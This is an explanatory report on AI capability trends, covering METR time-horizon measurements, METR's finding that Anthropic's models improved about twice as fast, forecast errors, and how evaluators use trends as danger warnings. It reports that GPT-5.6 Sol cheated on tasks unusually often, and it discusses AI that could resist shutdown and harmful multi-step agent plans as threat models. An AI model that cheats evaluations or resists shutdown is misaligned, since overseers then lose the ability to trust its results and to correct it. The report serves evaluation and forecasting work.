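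*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) covers a wider range of work, using existing benchmarks and estimates of how long their tasks take people. Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by sight grew at a similar rate, while those for self-driving cars grew much more slowly. Fast exponential growth is therefore not limited to METR's own task suite. But the comparison ends in mid-2025, and many of its human times are rough estimates, so it provides little evidence about changes between individual releases.

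### METR's investigation of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported a more recent speed-up at Anthropic. The investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff and included interviews with about fifteen people at Anthropic. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

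The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes scores for models the company has not released. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors), quotes METR's summary of the other data it saw. They included:

- records of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models and how much computation it uses for training
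- staff numbers, and which advances Anthropic credits to which people
- the amount of code staff wrote and the amount Anthropic spent on running AI agents
- internal surveys about how much AI speeds up the work

METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on this and the other evidence, METR judges that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

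Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices in the analysis, and that including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says the estimate may have dropped because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. nostalgebraist's explanation would also account for the drop. If other companies had already sped up in 2024, adding their models would raise the old rate and make the change in late 2025 look smaller.

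METR also notes limits to its figure as a whole. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would inflate any ratio to that period's growth. But automating more research tasks could speed up progress further, so the figure could become too low.

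METR is much less certain about the causes, which matter for what happens next. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup in Anthropic's progress by October 2026, but that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

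Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information and redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose the fact of the redactions and which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them.

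### One step at Mythos, or a faster rate?

The unreleased models are directly relevant to whether Claude Mythos Preview was a level shift or part of a bend. Up to Claude Opus 4.6, the AECI scores of Anthropic's leading models had risen by about 13.6 points a year. By Anthropic's calculation, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend. That is five months of extra progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview, was only one point above the trend, within the trend's error.

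*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article about the result, argued that Anthropic had made at least six months of progress in two months, and asked whether a faster trend had begun. Todd pointed out at the time that Mythos was a single data point, and that an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training computation might explain the result.

METR's time horizons offer some support for a step at Mythos Preview, but only at the 80% level, where the upper limit of the suite matters less. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours, which is 3.4 times Opus 4.6's 70 minutes. The 131-day trend predicts a ratio of 1.3 to 1.6, depending on the date used. Part of the gap probably comes from Opus 4.6's flat success curve, because using its shared-slope value of 96 minutes lowers the ratio to 2.5. That is still above the trend, but 80% horizons are very uncertain.

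thezvi describes the reading that public models allow: progress stepped up once at Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate. The next table shows why later models were needed to test it. It gives the AECI points gained since October 2025 under three simple assumptions, with the old rate at 13.6 points a year and the step in April 2026.

| | April 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
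| Old rate throughout | 6.8 | 10.2 | 13.6 |
| One step of 5.8 points, then the old rate | 12.6 | 16.0 | 19.4 |
| 1.9 times the old rate since October 2025 | 12.9 | 19.4 | 25.8 |

The predictions from the step and the faster rate differ by 0.3 points in April, far too little to detect. By October they differ by more than six points, as much as Mythos Preview's lead over the old trend.

The unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, provide data for the later months. Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. If there had been a single step, adding later models should have lowered the figure. In the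 table's single-step case, average growth since October 2025 falls from 1.9 times the old rate in April to 1.4 times by October.

thezvi concludes that the unreleased models rule out the story of a single step. The evidence does favour a faster rate, but less decisively than that. A step alone would give a ratio of about 1.4, or slightly more if an analyst fitted a line to all the points. That is just below METR's confidence interval and well within the range that METR obtained from other analysis choices.

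A step and a faster rate could also both have happened. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate matched the points well. The table gives a similar rate. If 5.8 of the year's 25.8 points came from one step, the other 20 amount to growth at 1.5 times the old rate. METR's error bars are wide, so dprkay also allows that the true scores might follow a single straight line or a smooth exponential.

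The timing makes it harder to argue that Mythos itself caused the faster rate, because researchers need time to learn to use a better model, and the models they then build take time to train. dprkay tried a version in which growth sped up only ten weeks after an early Mythos Preview became available, and the later rate was 1.69 times the old one. If AI assistance caused the speed-up but took months to have an effect, an earlier model such as Claude Opus 4.5 is more likely to have started it.

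Growth rates also differ between series of Anthropic's models. dprkay's line through the recent Opus models rises by 34.8 points a year, and the one through the Mythos models rises by 27 to 29. The Opus models can't keep gaining at that rate without overtaking the Mythos models. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, may explain the faster rise. If so, the Opus line would flatten once those models caught up, and a forecast based only on them would overestimate long-term growth.

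METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. As dprkay notes, METR may be referring only to the change in the growth rate. Mythos could still have produced a jump by being much larger than its predecessors, as Todd suggested, without any lasting change in how fast Anthropic increases its training computation.

### How release dates can turn smooth progress into steps

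METR's chart plots models by release date, but developers finish them earlier. If the delay were the same for every model, the curve would shift to the right and keep its shape. When the delay varies, steady progress in training can look like a slow period followed by a jump.

In this invented series, the horizon doubles every four months, and the developer finishes a new model every four months. The developer holds the third model back for five months instead of two.

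| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | month 0 | month 4 | month 8 | month 12 |
| Released | month 2 | month 6 | month 13 | month 14 |
| Horizon | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h |
| Expected step from release dates | – | 2.0 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Observed step | – | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The third model looks disappointing because its horizon doubled in seven months. The fourth looks like a breakthrough because its horizon doubled in one. Nothing unusual happened in training. In general, a change in the delay gives a release a residual of

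residual = 2^((usual delay − actual delay) / doubling time)

With a four-month doubling time, a model released three months sooner after training than usual has a residual of 1.7, and one released three months later than usual has a residual of 0.6. Variation of that size would be enough to explain most of 2025's departures from the trend.

Delays of several months do occur. Anthropic finished Model 2 in July 2026 and had not released it when METR's report came out in November. But a shorter delay probably doesn't explain all of Mythos Preview's lead on the AECI. For that to explain the whole lead, Anthropic would have had to make the model available about five months sooner after training than it usually does, and many developers' usual delay is probably less than five months.

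Dating every model by the end of its training would remove this distortion, but mixing release dates with end-of-training dates creates another. Suppose models usually come out two months after training ends, and an analyst dates public models by release and unreleased ones by the end of training. The newest models would then appear two months too early relative to the others. Over a year, that would make a true speed-up of 1.6 look like 1.9.

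At least two of METR's unreleased points don't seem to have this problem. dprkay notes that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. That is about three weeks of progress at the new rate. A company's best internal model is usually a little ahead of its best public one, so including unreleased models only at the end of the series biases the growth rate slightly upwards. Here the gap is about 6% of the year's gain, too small to create the speed-up.

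Even with these corrections, faster progress on the AECI may not mean equally fast progress in everyday research. Naam initially saw no growth in OpenAI's records of its agents' real research tasks from January to July 2026. With data up to October, he finds growth, but much slower than METR's chart would predict, and an 80% horizon of only about 16 minutes. The gains are clearer on longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that from March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. On a logistic curve, that would be roughly one and a half to three doublings of the 50% horizon in seven months. The real-work data therefore support continued growth in the 50% horizon but can't show whether it came in steps.

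## How well has the trend predicted the next release, and how much warning does it give?

Forecasts made before a measurement are a fairer test of smooth growth than curves fitted afterwards, because the forecaster can't choose the starting date or the shape of the curve to suit the result. Epoch imitated such forecasts by predicting later releases from earlier ones, but it chose its eight curves after seeing the whole series.

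It helps to express a forecast error as time. A release whose time horizon is k times the predicted one arrives log₂ k doublings early. At the 131-day doubling time from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a release with 1.5 times the predicted horizon is 77 days early, and one with twice the predicted horizon is 131 days early.

### Forecasts for single releases

Shortly before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a forecaster on a discussion forum predicted a horizon of 2 hours 45 minutes. The forecaster started from o3's horizon of about 1.5 hours, applied the faster doubling time of four months to get three hours, and lowered that slightly because of early reports about the model. A horizon above six hours would have counted as a large jump. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes, about a month behind the forecast.

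That result fits the seven-month trend, which predicts 2 hours 16 minutes when extended from o3. But on METR's second task suite, the four-month trend is closer. o3 has a horizon of 121 minutes on that suite, so the seven-month trend predicts 175 minutes for GPT-5 and the four-month trend predicts 230, while the measured value is 214. Over the 113 days between the two models, the predictions differ by a factor of only 1.3, so a single release can't show which rate is right.

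The result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, also did little to distinguish the seven-month trend from the four-month one. METR first estimated the model's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, which was between the two trends' predictions and within the 95% interval of both. METR called the improvement on-trend. But the horizon had grown only by a factor of 1.2 in the 104 days since GPT-5, while even the seven-month trend predicts a factor of 1.4.

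Before METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an analyst asked social media followers to predict it. Their predictions averaged 7.9 hours, almost exactly what the trend of doubling every 131 days predicts from GPT-5.2's 6 hours. METR's corrected estimate of 12 hours is 1.5 times as long, which puts the model 79 days ahead of the trend. This was an error in the predicted level, since one release can't show whether the growth rate changed. With the shared-slope value of 8.4 hours, the model was only 12 days ahead.

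The analyst also tried to predict the horizon from other benchmarks, by putting models and benchmarks on one scale, as the ECI does, and converting that scale into horizons using eight models that METR had already measured. Opus 4.6 came out far ahead of GPT-5.3-Codex, largely because of a high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles whose estimated difficulty on the scale was very high. The analyst distrusted this result because companies choose which scores to publish, and guessed 8.7 hours instead.

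Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also did very well on ARC-AGI-2. Adding its scores to the fit lowered the estimated difficulty of those puzzles, which put GPT-5.3-Codex slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 even though neither model had changed.

### Forecasts for the end of 2026

In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted the longest measured horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. She reasoned that the long-run trend would give somewhat less than 20 hours and raised this a little because growth might have sped up. Her median implies a doubling time of about 178 days.

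On that path, the record would have reached 12 hours in early July. Opus 4.6 reached that level on 5 February, five months early. Cotra decided within weeks that her forecast was much too low. She based this on both the fitted horizon and the results on individual tasks. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of 19 software tasks that METR estimated at more than eight hours.

Her new guess was more than 100 hours by the end of the year, so she had raised her estimate of the growth rate as well as the level. If Opus 4.6 had raised only the level, and growth had continued at her original rate, the record would have reached about 43 hours. Reaching 100 hours requires a doubling every 108 days. Both 43 and 100 hours are beyond the range of the January suite.

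Cotra's January forecast for the ECI did better. She expected a record score of 169 at the end of 2026, and GPT-6 Astra had reached 167 by September. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the record would pass 169 about two months earlier than she expected.

The forecasts in a larger survey were further off. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists predicted the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The survey opened on 20 April, when the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among AI experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours.

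The experts' median forecast implies a doubling every 216 days, so in effect they used the seven-month trend. At that rate, the record would have reached 3 hours 6 minutes in early December, almost seven months later than it did. Even with a doubling time of 131 days, it would not have reached that length until early September. But the record doubled within 18 days of the survey's opening, which no plausible growth rate can produce, so most of the error was in the starting level rather than the growth rate. METR had tested Mythos Preview in March, before the survey began, so the experts were partly predicting the publication of an existing result.

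The figure of 3 hours 6 minutes is also lower than the four hours Naam gives for Mythos Preview. With the lower figure, the time horizon at 80% success grows 2.7-fold from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, instead of 3.4-fold. Using Opus 4.6's shared-slope value reduces the increase further, to 1.9-fold.

### Did forecasters have the wrong level or the wrong rate?

In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the leading models' time horizons, using only models released before February 2025. All eight later models had longer horizons than the line predicted, by a median factor of 3.6. That is 1.85 doublings, or about eight months of progress if horizons double every 131 days and a year if they double every 196 days.

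If the trend line was at the right level in February 2025 and only its slope was wrong, a doubling time of 131 days instead of 196 would have made its predictions too low by a factor of at most 2.1 by April 2026. The median factor was 3.6, which suggests that the line was already too low when the test began, or that growth was much faster than one doubling every 131 days.

Comparing releases one by one helps separate the two. The next table extends the 196-day trend from o1's 40 minutes in December 2024. The last column shows how far ahead of that trend each model would arrive if horizons had doubled every 131 days without noise.

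| Model | Predicted | Measured, TH1.1 | Ratio | Months early | Months early at a steady 131 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53 min | 60 min | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| o3 | 64 min | 121 min | 1.9 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 95 min | 214 min | 2.2 | 8 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.3 h | 5.3 h | 2.3 | 8 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 h | about 6 h | 2.4 | 8 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.0 h | about 12 h | 4.0 | 13 | 7 |

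The lead over the slow trend grew mainly with the releases of o3 and Opus 4.6. It rose by only about two months from o3 to GPT-5.2, so a one-off rise followed by growth at the old rate fits those four models nearly as well as a faster rate does. But a factor-of-two error in a measured time horizon shifts the lead in this table by more than six months, which could hide a steady increase or create the apparent steps.

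At least one forecast was too high. AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in 2025, included a curve with a steadily shrinking doubling time. GPT-5's 80% horizon of about 26 minutes fell below that curve. In the discussion on *tdko's Shortform*, one of the forecast's authors accepted that readers could fairly judge the team by its published curve, but argued that GPT-5 didn't strongly contradict the trajectories their underlying calculation produced.

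Forecasts for other benchmarks were also too low in some cases and too high in others. According to *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* by AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, progress on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench in 2025 was faster than forecasters had collectively expected. Some of the organisers had expected faster progress than occurred on RE-Bench and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems.

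The clearest error in forecasting the rate of progress concerned Anthropic. thezvi reports that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's estimate in November was about 2, though its range of plausible values starts at 1.3.

### Why a wrong doubling time costs more than one outlier

A twofold outlier makes every later prediction wrong by the same factor of two, but the error from a wrong doubling time grows. If a forecaster assumes 196 days and the truth is 131, the predicted horizon after d days is too low by a factor of

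2^(d/131 − d/196)

Forecasting with the wrong growth rate causes an error of only 1.1-fold after two months, but 1.9-fold after a year and 3.6-fold after two years. A wrong rate therefore matters less than a twofold outlier when forecasting just the next release, and more when forecasting beyond about 13 months.

Malo and colleagues show how this affects long forecasts by comparing two fits. The fast fit uses models since 2023 and gives a doubling time of 129 days, while the slow fit uses models since 2019.

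| Horizon | Fast fit | Slow fit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours at 50% success | Dec 2026 | Nov 2027 | 11 months |
| 167 hours at 50% success | Sep 2027 | Nov 2028 | 14 months |
| 167 hours at 80% success | Sep 2028 | Aug 2030 | 23 months |
| 2,000 hours at 80% success | Jan 2030 | Aug 2032 | 31 months |

If the starting horizon were twice as long, each of the fast fit's dates would come just over four months earlier. Malo and colleagues call the dates an extrapolation and note that the intervals around them leave out the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected that the 50% success horizon would reach 167 hours in mid-2029. Nineteen months later, Malo and colleagues' slow fit put that date about eight months earlier, and their fast fit put it nearly two years earlier.

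Forecasts become even less certain if the doubling time keeps changing. METR notes that in AI Futures' calculation, changing one parameter that controls how growth accelerates can move the predicted arrival of an AI able to automate programming from 2028 to 2050. In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* argued that such acceleration would eventually matter a great deal, but would probably not shorten average doubling times much before models reached a one-month horizon at 80% success. If so, a straight line could remain useful until 2028 or later. Cotra gives a reason to expect the line to stop being useful sooner, based on how people divide up long projects.

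### How evaluators use the trend as a warning

METR used its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to assess whether OpenAI's next models might become dangerous within about six months. It considered two dangers: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and AI that can obtain the resources to run itself and resist being shut down. Both could arise inside a company before it releases a model, so testing each finished product would give warning too late.

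METR therefore estimated how far the horizon could plausibly grow:

1. It redrew tasks and runs thousands of times, and each time estimated both the model's horizon and the growth rate of OpenAI's models.
2. It extended each of these trends from the new model, after moving the starting point 60 days back in case OpenAI had already used a similar model internally.
3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the results.

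This gave an upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. METR thought that most reasonable versions of the calculation would give less than 20 hours, and that even 20 hours was too short for either danger. Twenty hours is 1.5 times the upper bound, which again is 77 days of growth at the 131-day rate.

METR treated the projected horizon as a rough upper limit on real-world ability because agents had so far improved fairly smoothly and usually did worse in practice than on benchmarks. For example, models that could solve many hour-long programming tasks still made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

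Opus 4.6, released in February, had a first estimate of 14.5 hours, which was above the bound for April. The corrected estimate of 12 hours was just below it. Mythos Preview then exceeded the bound with an estimate of at least 16 hours. These results don't refute METR's calculation, because the bound applied to OpenAI and both models came from Anthropic. But a government has to watch every developer. If four companies each had an independent 2.5% chance of exceeding their own bound, the chance that at least one would do so is about 10%.

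METR's conclusion about danger held up better than the number. Half a year after the period that conclusion covered, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That is far below a tenfold acceleration, although the rate of model improvement is a different quantity from the speed of individual researchers.

METR also said its method can't predict an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computation, either of which could break the trend. It relied on OpenAI's assurances that the company knew of no reason to expect such surprises in the evaluated model, and did not verify them independently. At the time, METR had been making forecasts for only about eight months.

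### How many days are left

If the trend is steady, the time until models reach a horizon L is D × log₂(L/h), where D is the doubling time and h is the latest measured horizon. Suppose evaluators want new tests ready before any model reaches 40 hours, and the best measured model has a horizon of 12 hours. The table subtracts three allowances from the time calculated with this formula.

| Days left | 196-day doubling | 131-day doubling | 89-day doubling |
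|---|---|---|---|
| Growth from 12 to 40 hours | 340 | 228 | 155 |
| After allowing for a release twice as good as predicted | 144 | 97 | 66 |
| After allowing for 60 days of earlier use inside the company | 84 | 37 | 6 |
| After allowing 25 days to measure and publish | 59 | 12 | −19 |

At the fastest growth rate, the warning comes too late, so evaluators would have to start while the record time horizon is still well below 12 hours. The largest deduction from the warning time is for a single model with twice the expected time horizon, so jumps between releases matter even if the long-run growth rate is right.

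The last allowance is realistic. According to the update list on METR's page, METR published Claude Opus 4.5's horizon 25 days after the model's release, Opus 4.6's after 15 days and GPT-5.2's after 55. METR had some results ready on release day. The delay affects outsiders who rely on the public chart, but not evaluators with early access.

Sixty days may be too much or too little for internal use. Anthropic's unreleased models were only about three weeks of progress ahead of its public ones, but the company held one unreleased model back for more than three months.

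A warning also requires a task suite that extends beyond the chosen level. In August 2025, Redwood Research doubted that METR's tasks could measure horizons beyond about eight hours. That November, METR checked the limit by constructing a hypothetical agent with the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. Its horizon was about 10 hours, or 15.5 without seven faulty tasks, although picking the best result for every task biases these figures upwards. The suite was therefore close to its limit at the horizons that METR's safety margin covered.

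### A smooth horizon and a sudden change in behaviour

What agents can do can change abruptly even if their time horizon grows perfectly smoothly. Suppose a harmful plan consists of 20 one-hour tasks, the agent must complete all of them, and the results are independent. With a success curve of slope 1, the chances are as follows.

| Time horizon | 4 h | 8 h | 16 h | 32 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on one task | 80% | 89% | 94% | 97% |
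| Success on all 20 | 1% | 9% | 30% | 54% |

Three ordinary doublings take 13 months at the 131-day rate, and they can change a plan that is almost certain to fail into one that succeeds more often than not. Real agents may recover from failed steps, or fail the same kind of step every time, so the actual change could be more gradual or more abrupt.

Cotra describes a different kind of threshold, which depends on how well work can be divided. A one-hour debugging task is hard to divide, but a month-long project divides fairly well, and a project that takes several years almost always has to be divided. Agents that could reliably complete 80-hour tasks might therefore be able to handle projects of any size, with some agents planning and others doing the pieces. If so, the length of the tasks they could complete, measured in human working time, would rise very steeply even though each agent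 had improved only a little. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months. She nevertheless concluded in February 2026 that no solid trend could still rule out fully automated AI research within the year.

She also challenges the assumption that benchmarks set an upper limit on what agents can do. By then, agents had written a web browser and a compiler from very precise specifications. The results were imperfect, but such work would take people weeks or months, far longer than the agents' measured horizons.

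Naam found, by contrast, that agents do worse on real research tasks than the benchmark trends predict, so an evaluator who trusts the chart would warn too early. The disagreement is partly about which work matters, since precise specifications help agents and everyday research seldom has them. METR adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double how much work people can hand over, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take longer to fix.

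A time horizon measures what an agent can do but not how it chooses to act. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often, although its horizon under METR's standard rule was no longer than Opus 4.6's, so a forecast of the horizon could not have predicted the cheating. In its safety assessments, METR accounts for this by also examining the model's written reasoning and asking the developer how it trained the model.

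Anthropic's policy for managing its models' risks includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. About six weeks before METR published its investigation in November 2026, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi. After reading METR's report, Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.
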